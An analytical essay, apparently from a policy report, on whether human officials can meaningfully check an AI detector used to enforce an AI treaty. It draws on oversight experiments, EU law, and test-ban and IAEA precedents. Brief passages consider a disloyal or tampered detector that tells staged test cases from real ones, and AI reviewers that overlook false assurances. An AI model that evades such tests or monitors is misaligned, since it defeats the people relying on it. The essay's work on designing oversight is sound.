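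Blaming the official also directs attention to the less effective remedy, though after a scandal dismissing the official is easier and faster than improving the detector. Suppose a detector sends 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong, and an official catches 20% of the wrong ones, leaving 40 wrongful penalties. Replacing the official with someone twice as good at catching errors would reduce these to 30, whereas halving the detector's errors and keeping the same official would reduce them to 20.

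Elish's point also complicates the tracing condition. A treaty can always name a responsible official, but naming one does not ensure accountability, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understands the system well enough to be blamed fairly. If the official lacks that understanding, they become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the detector's errors. This also harms the accused country, because the people who could correct the detector have less reason to do so.

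### What carries over to enforcing agreements

The soldiers discussed in the weapons debate may have seconds to act, and a strike can't be undone. Treaty officials would usually have more time and milder measures. They would often decide as a group, and the country they accuse could answer. These differences help, but only under conditions that a treaty would have to create.

Singapore's argument that people have no time to intervene mostly fails for treaties, except in urgent shutdowns. But having time helps officials only if they have more than a bare verdict to examine.

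Reversible measures reduce the cost of a false alarm, but only if somebody discovers it. Let *r* be the chance that the error comes to light, *f* the cost of a wrongful measure that officials later reverse, and *F* the cost of one that they never reverse. The expected cost of acting wrongly is:

*rf* + (1 − *r*)*F*

Suppose missing a real violation does 1 unit of harm, a lasting wrongful suspension does 4, and a wrongful suspension that officials soon lift does 0.5. If wrongful suspensions are never discovered, officials should suspend only when the probability of a violation exceeds 80%. If half are discovered and soon lifted, the threshold falls to about 69%, and if nine in ten are, it falls to about 46%. A report with a 48% chance of being true would then justify a suspension. Calling a suspension temporary lowers the threshold only if someone keeps investigating after it begins.

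Some accounts of control are hard to apply when a group decides. Sharkey imagines one person who deliberates, and tracing requires one person who understands. In a committee of 15 governments, each member may assume that another has studied the evidence, and afterwards each can say that the others agreed. Unlike a missile crew, a committee can also include members with opposing interests, and a member who expects to be accused next has a strong reason to ask how the detector works.

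The accused country's answer may be the largest difference, because it is evidence that the detector does not control. In the earlier example, officials received 90 true and 99 false reports. Suppose 70% of the innocent parties can produce records that clear them, and 10% of the guilty can produce convincing forgeries. If officials drop those cases, 81 true reports and about 30 false ones remain, so the probability of a violation rises from 48% to 73%.

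Secrecy weakens this protection. An innocent country might accept a penalty rather than show its rival the records that would clear it. If only 30% of innocent countries produce their records, 81 true and about 69 false reports remain, and the probability that a report is true rises only to 54%. A right to reply therefore protects innocent countries much better if they can show their records to someone who will not pass them on.

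The ICRC's approach to weapons suggests a further limit, on how many penalties one decision can authorise. Its delegate wanted the UN text to restore a reference to the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may make under one authorisation. A treaty body that approved penalties for every report above a certain confidence would likewise be authorising many penalties with one decision. If each report has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten penalties is wrong. With 100 penalties, that chance is more than 99%, and about five would be wrong on average. A cap on the number would oblige officials to look again before the errors accumulated, though it would not make any report more reliable.

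Some of the weapons debate doesn't carry over to an AI treaty. Under the law of war, an attacker must already consider questions such as whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A new AI treaty would at first have no comparable body of law, so its officials would have fewer criteria to judge by unless the treaty defined what makes a breach serious. The weapons debate also focuses on wrongful attacks, where human control means the ability to prevent the attack. Members of an AI treaty may care just as much about violations that nobody acts on.

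### When a score is the decision

European courts have approached the problem through the rights of the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

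The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score, citing trade secrecy. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

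The Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also noted that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law, because the lender would be legally responsible without being able to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible.

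In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court attached legal duties to real authority. A treaty could do the same by treating the detector's report as a decision whenever officials draw strongly on it. The detector's operators would then owe the accused country an explanation and a chance to contest the report. The ruling would only be a model for the treaty, because the regulation protects individuals, not states.

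The court ruled on trade secrecy again in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the information to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. The sealed room in Cankaya's proposal has a similar purpose, but its auditor returns only a verdict, whereas a judge can order disclosure and question the company.

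"Draws strongly" is hard to apply because the rate at which officials agree with a detector does not show how much it changed their decisions. Suppose they penalise 95% of the sites it reports. If they would have penalised 90% of those sites after reading the same evidence without the report, the detector changed few decisions, but if they would have penalised only 5%, it changed most of them. A court might well find that people in Tao's nuclear experiment did not draw strongly on the reliable AI's false warning, because most did not follow it, even though it more than tripled the share who attacked.

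### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act regulates the people who supervise a system as well as the effect of its output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics and employment.

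The requirements mostly concern what a person is able to do. An official may have the training, the authority and a working stop button and still approve every report without reading it. The act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might include a treaty detector.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

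The benefit depends on the two officials judging separately. If each catches 20% of wrong reports and they judge independently, together they catch 36%. If the second official sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, they still catch only 20%. The rule also stops more correct reports, because either official can block one. Suppose five of every 100 reports are wrong, and each official mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones. Adding the second official prevents 0.8 more wrongful penalties and lets about 1.9 more violations pass. A second official is worthwhile if a wrongful penalty is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation, which may be true of a long shutdown but not of an inspection.

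### Colorado's presumption

A Colorado rule from November 2026 presumes that if a decision-maker saw an automated score, the score mattered to the decision. Most defences of human oversight start from the opposite assumption. Under the rule, an organisation that wants to deny the score's influence has the burden of disproving it, whereas under the "draws strongly" test, someone must establish that the human relied heavily on the machine.

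This presumption fits the experimental findings better than a test of near-total reliance does, because a report can change many decisions even when most people reject it. It also avoids questions about an official's state of mind that the official may be unable to answer. But relying on an accurate score can be sensible, so influence is not necessarily a fault. The presumption is most useful for deciding which cases deserve an explanation and an appeal.

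A presumption based on what officials saw would also do little about selection. If a detector uses a score to decide which sites to report and then removes the score from the report, the score still determines which countries come before officials, even though they never see it. To cover selection, a treaty would need to presume influence whenever a case reached officials through the detector.

The natural way to rebut such a presumption is to compare decisions made with and without the score. Suppose officials judge 200 similar cases, see the score in a random half, and impose a penalty in 60% of each half. The best estimate is that the score made no difference on average, but the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. A treaty body handling a dozen serious cases a year would need more than 16 years to collect even that much evidence.

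## Procedures that make reviewers check the report

A law can give officials the training and authority to reject a report, but it can't make them examine it. Researchers, airports and software developers have tried several procedures that might get reviewers to do so. Most aim to reduce deference, the first premise of the objection. Only a few affect which cases the detector selects or how it frames them.

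### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a decision so that the person has to think about it. In the best-known version, reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. This should reduce deference and anchoring. It might also weaken the effect of framing, because reviewers form a view of the evidence before they read the detector's description of it.

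*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gave early support for such procedures. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

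When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. On these rough figures, forcing helps only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. A treaty detector could easily be wrong that often, because most of its reports may be false when violations are rare.

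The results combine all three forcing designs, so they do not show the effect of committing first on its own. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so officials who could choose their own procedure might choose a less effective one.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested committing first by itself, with discouraging results. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others classified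 each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Committing first did not improve performance overall. On the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and picture in these recordings as an extra sign of malfunction. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference is −2 to 27 percentage points. The result makes a large benefit from committing first unlikely in those conditions, but it is weak evidence that the procedure does harm.

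Participants' first, unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment. Once the AI began to fail, these answers were more accurate than the ones they gave with its help, so participants were abandoning some useful judgments. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence fell faster than their trust in it. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the AI's decline without a prompt.

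If an official's initial judgment contradicted the detector's report, a treaty body could investigate further instead of letting the official quietly change it. Recording initial judgments would also show how often the detector's reports changed decisions. As with inspections, the files would have to include some that the detector had not flagged. Otherwise, officials would know before judging a file that the detector had flagged it.

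### Planted false reports

Planted false reports can measure how much officials defer to the detector's reports. Someone gives officials a report with an error that a careful reader could find, then records whether they reject it. This provides reports known to be wrong, which the override test usually lacks outside the laboratory.

Planting errors in an AI system's suggestions can reveal how much reviewers rely on them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

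Airports already plant fake threats on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests.

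But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the planted images were probably easier to spot. Planted false reports that are easy to spot would likewise make treaty officials look more careful than they are. They would also test whether officials reject a false accusation, which is a different skill from noticing a threat, as airport tests require.

Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger from weaker screeners with even modest reliability took about 100 planted images per screener. Treaty officials might not see that many reports in a year, but fewer would be enough to identify an official who approves reports without checking them. For example, if an official approves all 20 planted false reports, the treaty body can be 95% confident that they would catch fewer than about 14% of similar errors.

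Planted errors may also keep people alert. People often miss things that rarely occur. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that adding planted targets to laboratory letter searches helped people find the rare real ones. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones.

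Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback worked, but they also led people to report more targets that weren't there. In the breast-screening study, inserting test cases was no better than having a second reader.

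The need for close resemblance seriously limits the use of planted reports in treaty enforcement. These reports would train officials to catch the kinds of error that the people planting them had anticipated, but a rival who tampered with the detector would try to produce a different kind.

A planted accusation against a real country could also leak, or officials could act on it before anyone withdrew it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. But they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

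The airport's covert tests suggest that planted cases could also address selection. A country could secretly arrange with the treaty body to stage a harmless violation at one of its own sites. The body would then know if the detector failed to flag it.

### Raw evidence and a separate source

People often fail to use evidence even when they have it. In the heart-sound trial, participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. The students in the 1999 flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them. Access to a site's logs would let treaty officials check a report, but would not ensure that they did.

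One solution is to have other staff check each report before officials read it. They could compare each factual claim with the logs and list any contradictions, without recommending a penalty. This would reduce deference to the detector, and might also expose misleading framing if the staff added relevant facts missing from the report.

Logs from flagged sites don't address selection, but a separate source, such as electricity records, can. A source is separate only if its data could contradict the detector's report. Electricity readings that the detector collects and passes on would not qualify, because one fault or act of tampering could affect both the readings and the report.

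The benefit also depends on the people who use the second source working independently of the report. In the earlier example, interviews that supported the report raised the probability of a violation from 48% to 88%. If the interviewers had read the report first and agreed with it three times in ten regardless of what they heard, the probability would have risen only to 68%.

### Fewer cases and protection for dissent

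Officials can't check reports properly if they have too many of them. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes this point about algorithms in general, noting that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Airport security offers some evidence on workload. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2% at first and then faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. These figures are a poor guide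 to how many treaty reports an official could handle, because reading a file is very different from screening bags.

Limiting caseloads also creates the problem of choosing which reports to review. In the earlier example of computing jobs, the detector sent 1,089 reports, of which 90 were true. If officials had time to review only 400, chosen at random, they would see about 33 of the real violations. If the other reports lapsed, about 57 real violations would go unpunished, and if they took effect automatically, most penalties would have no human review. Letting the detector choose the most important 400 would give it more control over who gets punished. The detector could also make officials less likely to review a particular case by sending hundreds of others.

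Even officials with enough time may approve a report because disagreeing could harm their careers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. Their case is plausible, but they do not measure how many more errors reviewers would catch under these changes.

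Their last recommendation would be hard to follow in a treaty body, since a rival government benefits from penalties against the accused country. A simpler step would be to require equally detailed reasons for approving and rejecting a report, so that approval no longer saves work.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system could review every report without getting tired or fearing for its career. But it might check reports that flag a problem more carefully than reports that find none, as language models did with a code-analysis tool's notes in Liu and Gao's October 2026 study.

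One model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When told to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. So the model could usually identify false assurances, but it often didn't dispute them unless it was told to check each claim.

Some of the remedies for people worked poorly on the models as well. Having a model reach a verdict before it saw the notes raised accuracy by only five percentage points when the assurances were false. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even though that line contradicted the false notes. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% at first, but on new code accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. A treaty body should therefore test an AI reviewer on cases that its developers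 did not use to design it.

The separate check that Liu and Gao found more effective would have a drawback in treaty enforcement. When the same model checked claims one by one, it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. If an AI reviewer treated violation reports the same way, starting with 90 true reports and 99 false ones, it would pass on about 50 true reports and 21 false ones. The probability that a report was true would rise from 48% to 70%, but reports of about 40 real violations would not reach officials.

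An AI reviewer could therefore reduce deference to the first machine but also take over some of its power to select what officials see. To limit this, the body could send officials every report with the reviewer's objections, instead of letting the reviewer discard reports.

### Loss of skill among overseers

Even a good procedure may become less effective as officials lose the ability to judge cases for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to supervise. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which she called an irony of automation, that the more work a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

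The evidence for this is suggestive but contested. Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections, which are that the patients in the two periods differed, the study covered only 19 doctors, and secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly.

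Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how a better machine could make this problem worse. In their mathematical model, an organisation pays for its staff to practise checking work without an automated checker. With a weaker checker, staff and machine together catch 86.8% of errors, and staff alone catch 75% when the checker first fails. With a better checker, staff and machine together catch 99.3%, but the organisation stops paying for routine practice, and staff alone catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. These figures are calculated from chosen assumptions, not observed, but they show that good results with a machine can hide how poorly staff would check without it.

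Retraining staff after a failure would not help with the decisions they make before the new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at the required level until then, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it needs (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

Some industries therefore require regular practice. As Gan and Gan describe, US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A treaty could require officials to judge a minimum number of cases each quarter without the detector, some of which would come from random audits.

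Officials under a new AI treaty might have little skill in recognising violations at first, and might never learn if the detector handled every case from the start. For an initial period, the treaty body could have officials investigate sites themselves and compare their findings with the detector's only afterwards.

### Green's demand for proof

Green raises a broader objection than tight schedules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that governments require human oversight on the untested assumption that people can provide it. The evidence suggests they often can't, particularly when the algorithm generally performs better than they do.

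Green argues that a requirement for human oversight that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets the developers and the agency blame the human overseer when the algorithm causes harm. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that case before they adopt the system.

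Governments have not generally followed this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that US policymakers are quickly making human review the default safeguard for AI in government.

For a treaty, Green's demand could mean holding a trial before any report leads to a penalty. Suppose officials review 50 false reports and 50 true ones without knowing which are which, and reject 20 of the false reports and 5 of the true ones. The difference in rejection rates is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 46. This would be good evidence that the officials can tell true reports from false ones, at least for errors like those in the trial.

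The parties would also have to agree on what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people using AI should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. When the AI was 90% accurate, their participants were right only 81% of the time. After the AI got worse, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone.

Another approach is to assume that human review adds little. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a proposal by the scholar Price that regulators test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, and that experts check random samples once it is in use. A treaty detector that passed this test would not depend on officials catching its mistakes.

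Green's argument is strongest when an agency could continue without the algorithm. Parties to an AI treaty might have no other way to monitor thousands of sites, and waiting for proof could leave violations undetected. They could still start using the detector to choose sites for inspection and withhold penalties until officials had passed a trial. His concern about false reassurance still applies, because a government that believed officials would catch the errors might accept a detector it would otherwise reject.

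### When no human can evaluate the evidence

The hardest case is an accurate detector whose reasoning no person can follow. For example, it might infer from tiny variations in the activity of thousands of chips that a company had trained a forbidden model. Officials with all the measurements and months to study them might still be unable to tell whether the conclusion was right.

| Procedure | What it would still achieve |
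|---|---|
| Committing first | Officials would record a guess |
| Planted false reports | The body would learn that officials cannot spot errors, but they would not get better at it |
| Staged violations | The body could still test whether the detector flags known cases |
| Access to raw evidence | Outside experts might use it later, but officials could not |
| A separate source | Officials could still use it, if they understood it on its own |
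| Smaller caseloads | Officials would have more time, but nothing useful to do with it |
| Protection for dissent | Officials could safely object, but would need grounds from elsewhere |
| A second AI | It might find errors, but officials would have to trust it as well |
| Practice without the detector | Officials could improve at other kinds of investigation, but not at judging this evidence |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits still work when a reviewer's judgment fades. That is reasonable for people who are tired or out of practice, but rest doesn't help an official read evidence that nobody understands. Requiring a first opinion or a written justification would then be a formality, and it might do harm by giving the accused country the impression that someone had assessed the evidence against it.

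The procedures that still work let people check the detector's conclusion without following its reasoning. The parties know the right answer for a staged violation because they arranged it. If the detector flags all of 60 staged violations, they can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of violations like those. They could estimate its false alarm rate the same way, using sites that inspectors had already confirmed were following the rules. As with tests for biased framing, the staged cases would have to be hard for a disloyal detector to distinguish from real ones.

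Such tests would justify some trust in the detector's record, but officials still couldn't say why a particular company was guilty. Separate evidence, such as purchase records, electricity use and interviews with staff, might show that the company had trained the model even if nobody could interpret the chip measurements. A treaty could therefore allow an unexplainable report to trigger an inspection but not a penalty. If the inspectors found no evidence that people could evaluate, the company would go unpunished, and some guilty companies would escape this way.

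## Treaty bodies that separate findings from judgment

Under some arms-control agreements, including those on nuclear tests and nuclear material, technical staff already find violations and governments judge them. The history of these agreements shows how governments with opposing interests respond to a violation report, which experiments on individual reviewers could not show.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

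The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, but most of its monitoring stations are already working. Host countries own and operate the stations, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, coordinates the network. The stations record vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans and the air, among other things, and send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

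CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how software then looks for signals in each station's data and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. Without human intervention, the software produces a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six, using more data each time.

Analysts then review every event on the third list. They delete events that never happened, separate ones the software merged, correct locations and search for events the software missed. This roughly halves the number of events. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, estimate that analysts find about 17% of the events in the final bulletin by searching. On these figures, a bulletin of 100 events would start as an automatic list of about 200. Analysts would keep about 83 of those and find the other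 17 themselves.

These analysts do more than approve the software's output. They can find events it missed because they have the original recordings, whereas the decider in the proposed AI arrangement sees only flagged cases. However, a machine-learning program suggests some of the missed events, so the analysts' search is not wholly independent of machines.

After the analysts finish, software removes events that look natural, such as those too deep underground to be explosions. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect it to remove about 32% of events. Another 35% are too small for it to consider, and 19% have too little data. The software examines the remaining 14%, about 5,000 events a year, but cannot rule them out. Almost all of these must be harmless, since only six of the roughly 815,000 events that analysts listed from 2000 to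 2024 were announced nuclear tests, all by North Korea.

The organisation decided not to use one screening test, which compares two types of seismic wave, because it might remove a real explosion. Most users seem to prefer the longer list. The analysts' bulletin has 117 subscriptions, while the version without the natural-looking events has 15. A machine's selection has less influence when readers can easily see what it left out.

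### Why governments keep the final judgment

None of these bulletins identifies an event as a nuclear test. The treaty (CTBTO, 2023) leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. According to a US analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the treaty organisation's staff may not even say whether a country complied.

The treaty doesn't explain this rule, but two reasons seem plausible. Governments may combine the shared data with intelligence from their own satellites and sensors, which the staff in Vienna might never see. A verdict from the staff would also be an accusation against a government, possibly one that helps to fund and run the organisation.

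Deciding how much doubt to accept is also a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would confuse a test with an earthquake, but they could not say how much of that risk a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

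Governments need more than the bulletin to make real use of their right to judge, so the treaty gives every member all the data, raw and processed, and free expert help with particular events. A government can have the data centre apply that government's own screening criteria, or install its own software there. If it distrusts the centre's list, it can make another from the same recordings.

A government that suspects a test can demand an explanation within 48 hours or request an inspection. The accused country then has 72 hours to respond to an inspection request, and a council of 51 states must vote within 96 hours of the request, with 30 votes needed for approval. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote, and the inspectors cannot come from either country. Nobody has yet used these deadlines in a real dispute. Open Nuclear Network (2024) points out that requests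 for explanation have received far less attention than the sensors and the inspections.

### The finding against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and use it peacefully. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 countries. The board can find that a country has broken its obligations and report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

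In November 2024, the board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. His response, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which had been part of a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. UN News (2025) reported that Grossi told the board Iran had given no technically credible explanation for man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept hidden.

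On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution. Nineteen countries voted for it and eleven abstained. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran had done so. It also put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

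Iran immediately announced a new uranium enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The timing does not show that the vote led to them. According to a September report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. By then, less than three weeks after the finding, the agency had lost most of the access its findings depended on.

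### How far the board relied on the agency's account

The board's resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites conclusions of Grossi or his agency in five paragraphs of its preamble and refers to his report for details of Iran's failures. The board itself decided that these failures amounted to non-compliance and chose the response. Much of the agency's evidence is confidential, so a government without its own intelligence on Iran had no equivalent of the recordings that test-ban members receive. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group, also read the report and recommended censure and referral to the Security Council. Because the institute and the board were reading the same report, their agreement does not independently confirm its findings.

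IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces Iran's reply, which the agency sent to all its members nine days before the vote. Iran complained about both selection and framing. It objected that the report covered four sites when the board's earlier resolution had mentioned two, and reopened a case the agency had closed in 2004. This objection is weak, because the board had asked about "past and present outstanding issues". Iran also complained that much of the evidence came from Israel, its enemy.

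The dispute over framing was about demolition at the sites. The report treated it as "sanitization", meaning the removal of evidence. Iran attributed it to a new road at one site and people scavenging for scrap metal at another. A government that could not examine the sites would have to choose between these descriptions based largely on whom it trusted.

Iran's most serious complaint was that the agency had published several allegations without first raising them with Iran, including claims about explosively driven neutron sources, which can help to trigger a nuclear weapon. The agency seems to have disagreed about at least one of them, since Iran's reply disputes a footnote about information Iran had supposedly received. If Iran is right, it had only 12 days to answer these allegations before the vote, and the board's members read the agency's conclusions before Iran's answers. But Iran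 is not neutral, and its main explanation for the uranium particles was sabotage.

The board's members did not all defer to the report. Nineteen governments voted in favor, three voted against, and 11 abstained, perhaps because they doubted the evidence or wanted to protect diplomacy. Other votes on Iran split similarly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Censured Iran for not cooperating |
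| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Called on Iran to comply fully |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the finding but delayed referral |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China cast the only votes against the 2024 resolution censuring Iran, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that they also voted against the November 2025 resolution, after which Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections. By June 2026 the case against Iran had changed considerably. The board's main concern in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) was that the agency had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. But the number of votes against hardly changed,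 which suggests that some governments' votes depended little on each report's contents.

The voting threshold can also change the outcome. The test-ban council needs 59% of its members to approve an inspection. The June 2025 finding would have failed under that rule, because only 54% of the board voted for it.

### When governments ignore or disbelieve a report

In September 2026, the board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He did not deny that inspectors lacked access to the bombed sites, but said granting safe access was impossible after the attacks. The Arms Control Association considers council action unlikely, because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any measure (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). After the board reported Iran in 2006, the council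 ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. The procedure was the same both times, so the difference in the council's expected response comes mainly from what the great powers want.

Governments can also disbelieve a report that clears a country. In March 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991.

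Real technical doubts can make disbelief easier to defend. Daley's example is a country muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which was possible in principle but hard in practice. Opponents of a test ban could assume that a cheat would overcome every difficulty, and then argue that no monitoring system was good enough. Critics of an AI detector would have plenty of similar doubts to raise, because nobody could show that the detector had no undiscovered weakness.

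A report that harms one country usually helps another, so at least one government has a reason to look for mistakes. Rival states are therefore unlikely to approve nearly every report, contrary to the objection's first premise. But a government that rejects every report about its ally is not checking them either, so it fails the override test just as one that approves every report does.

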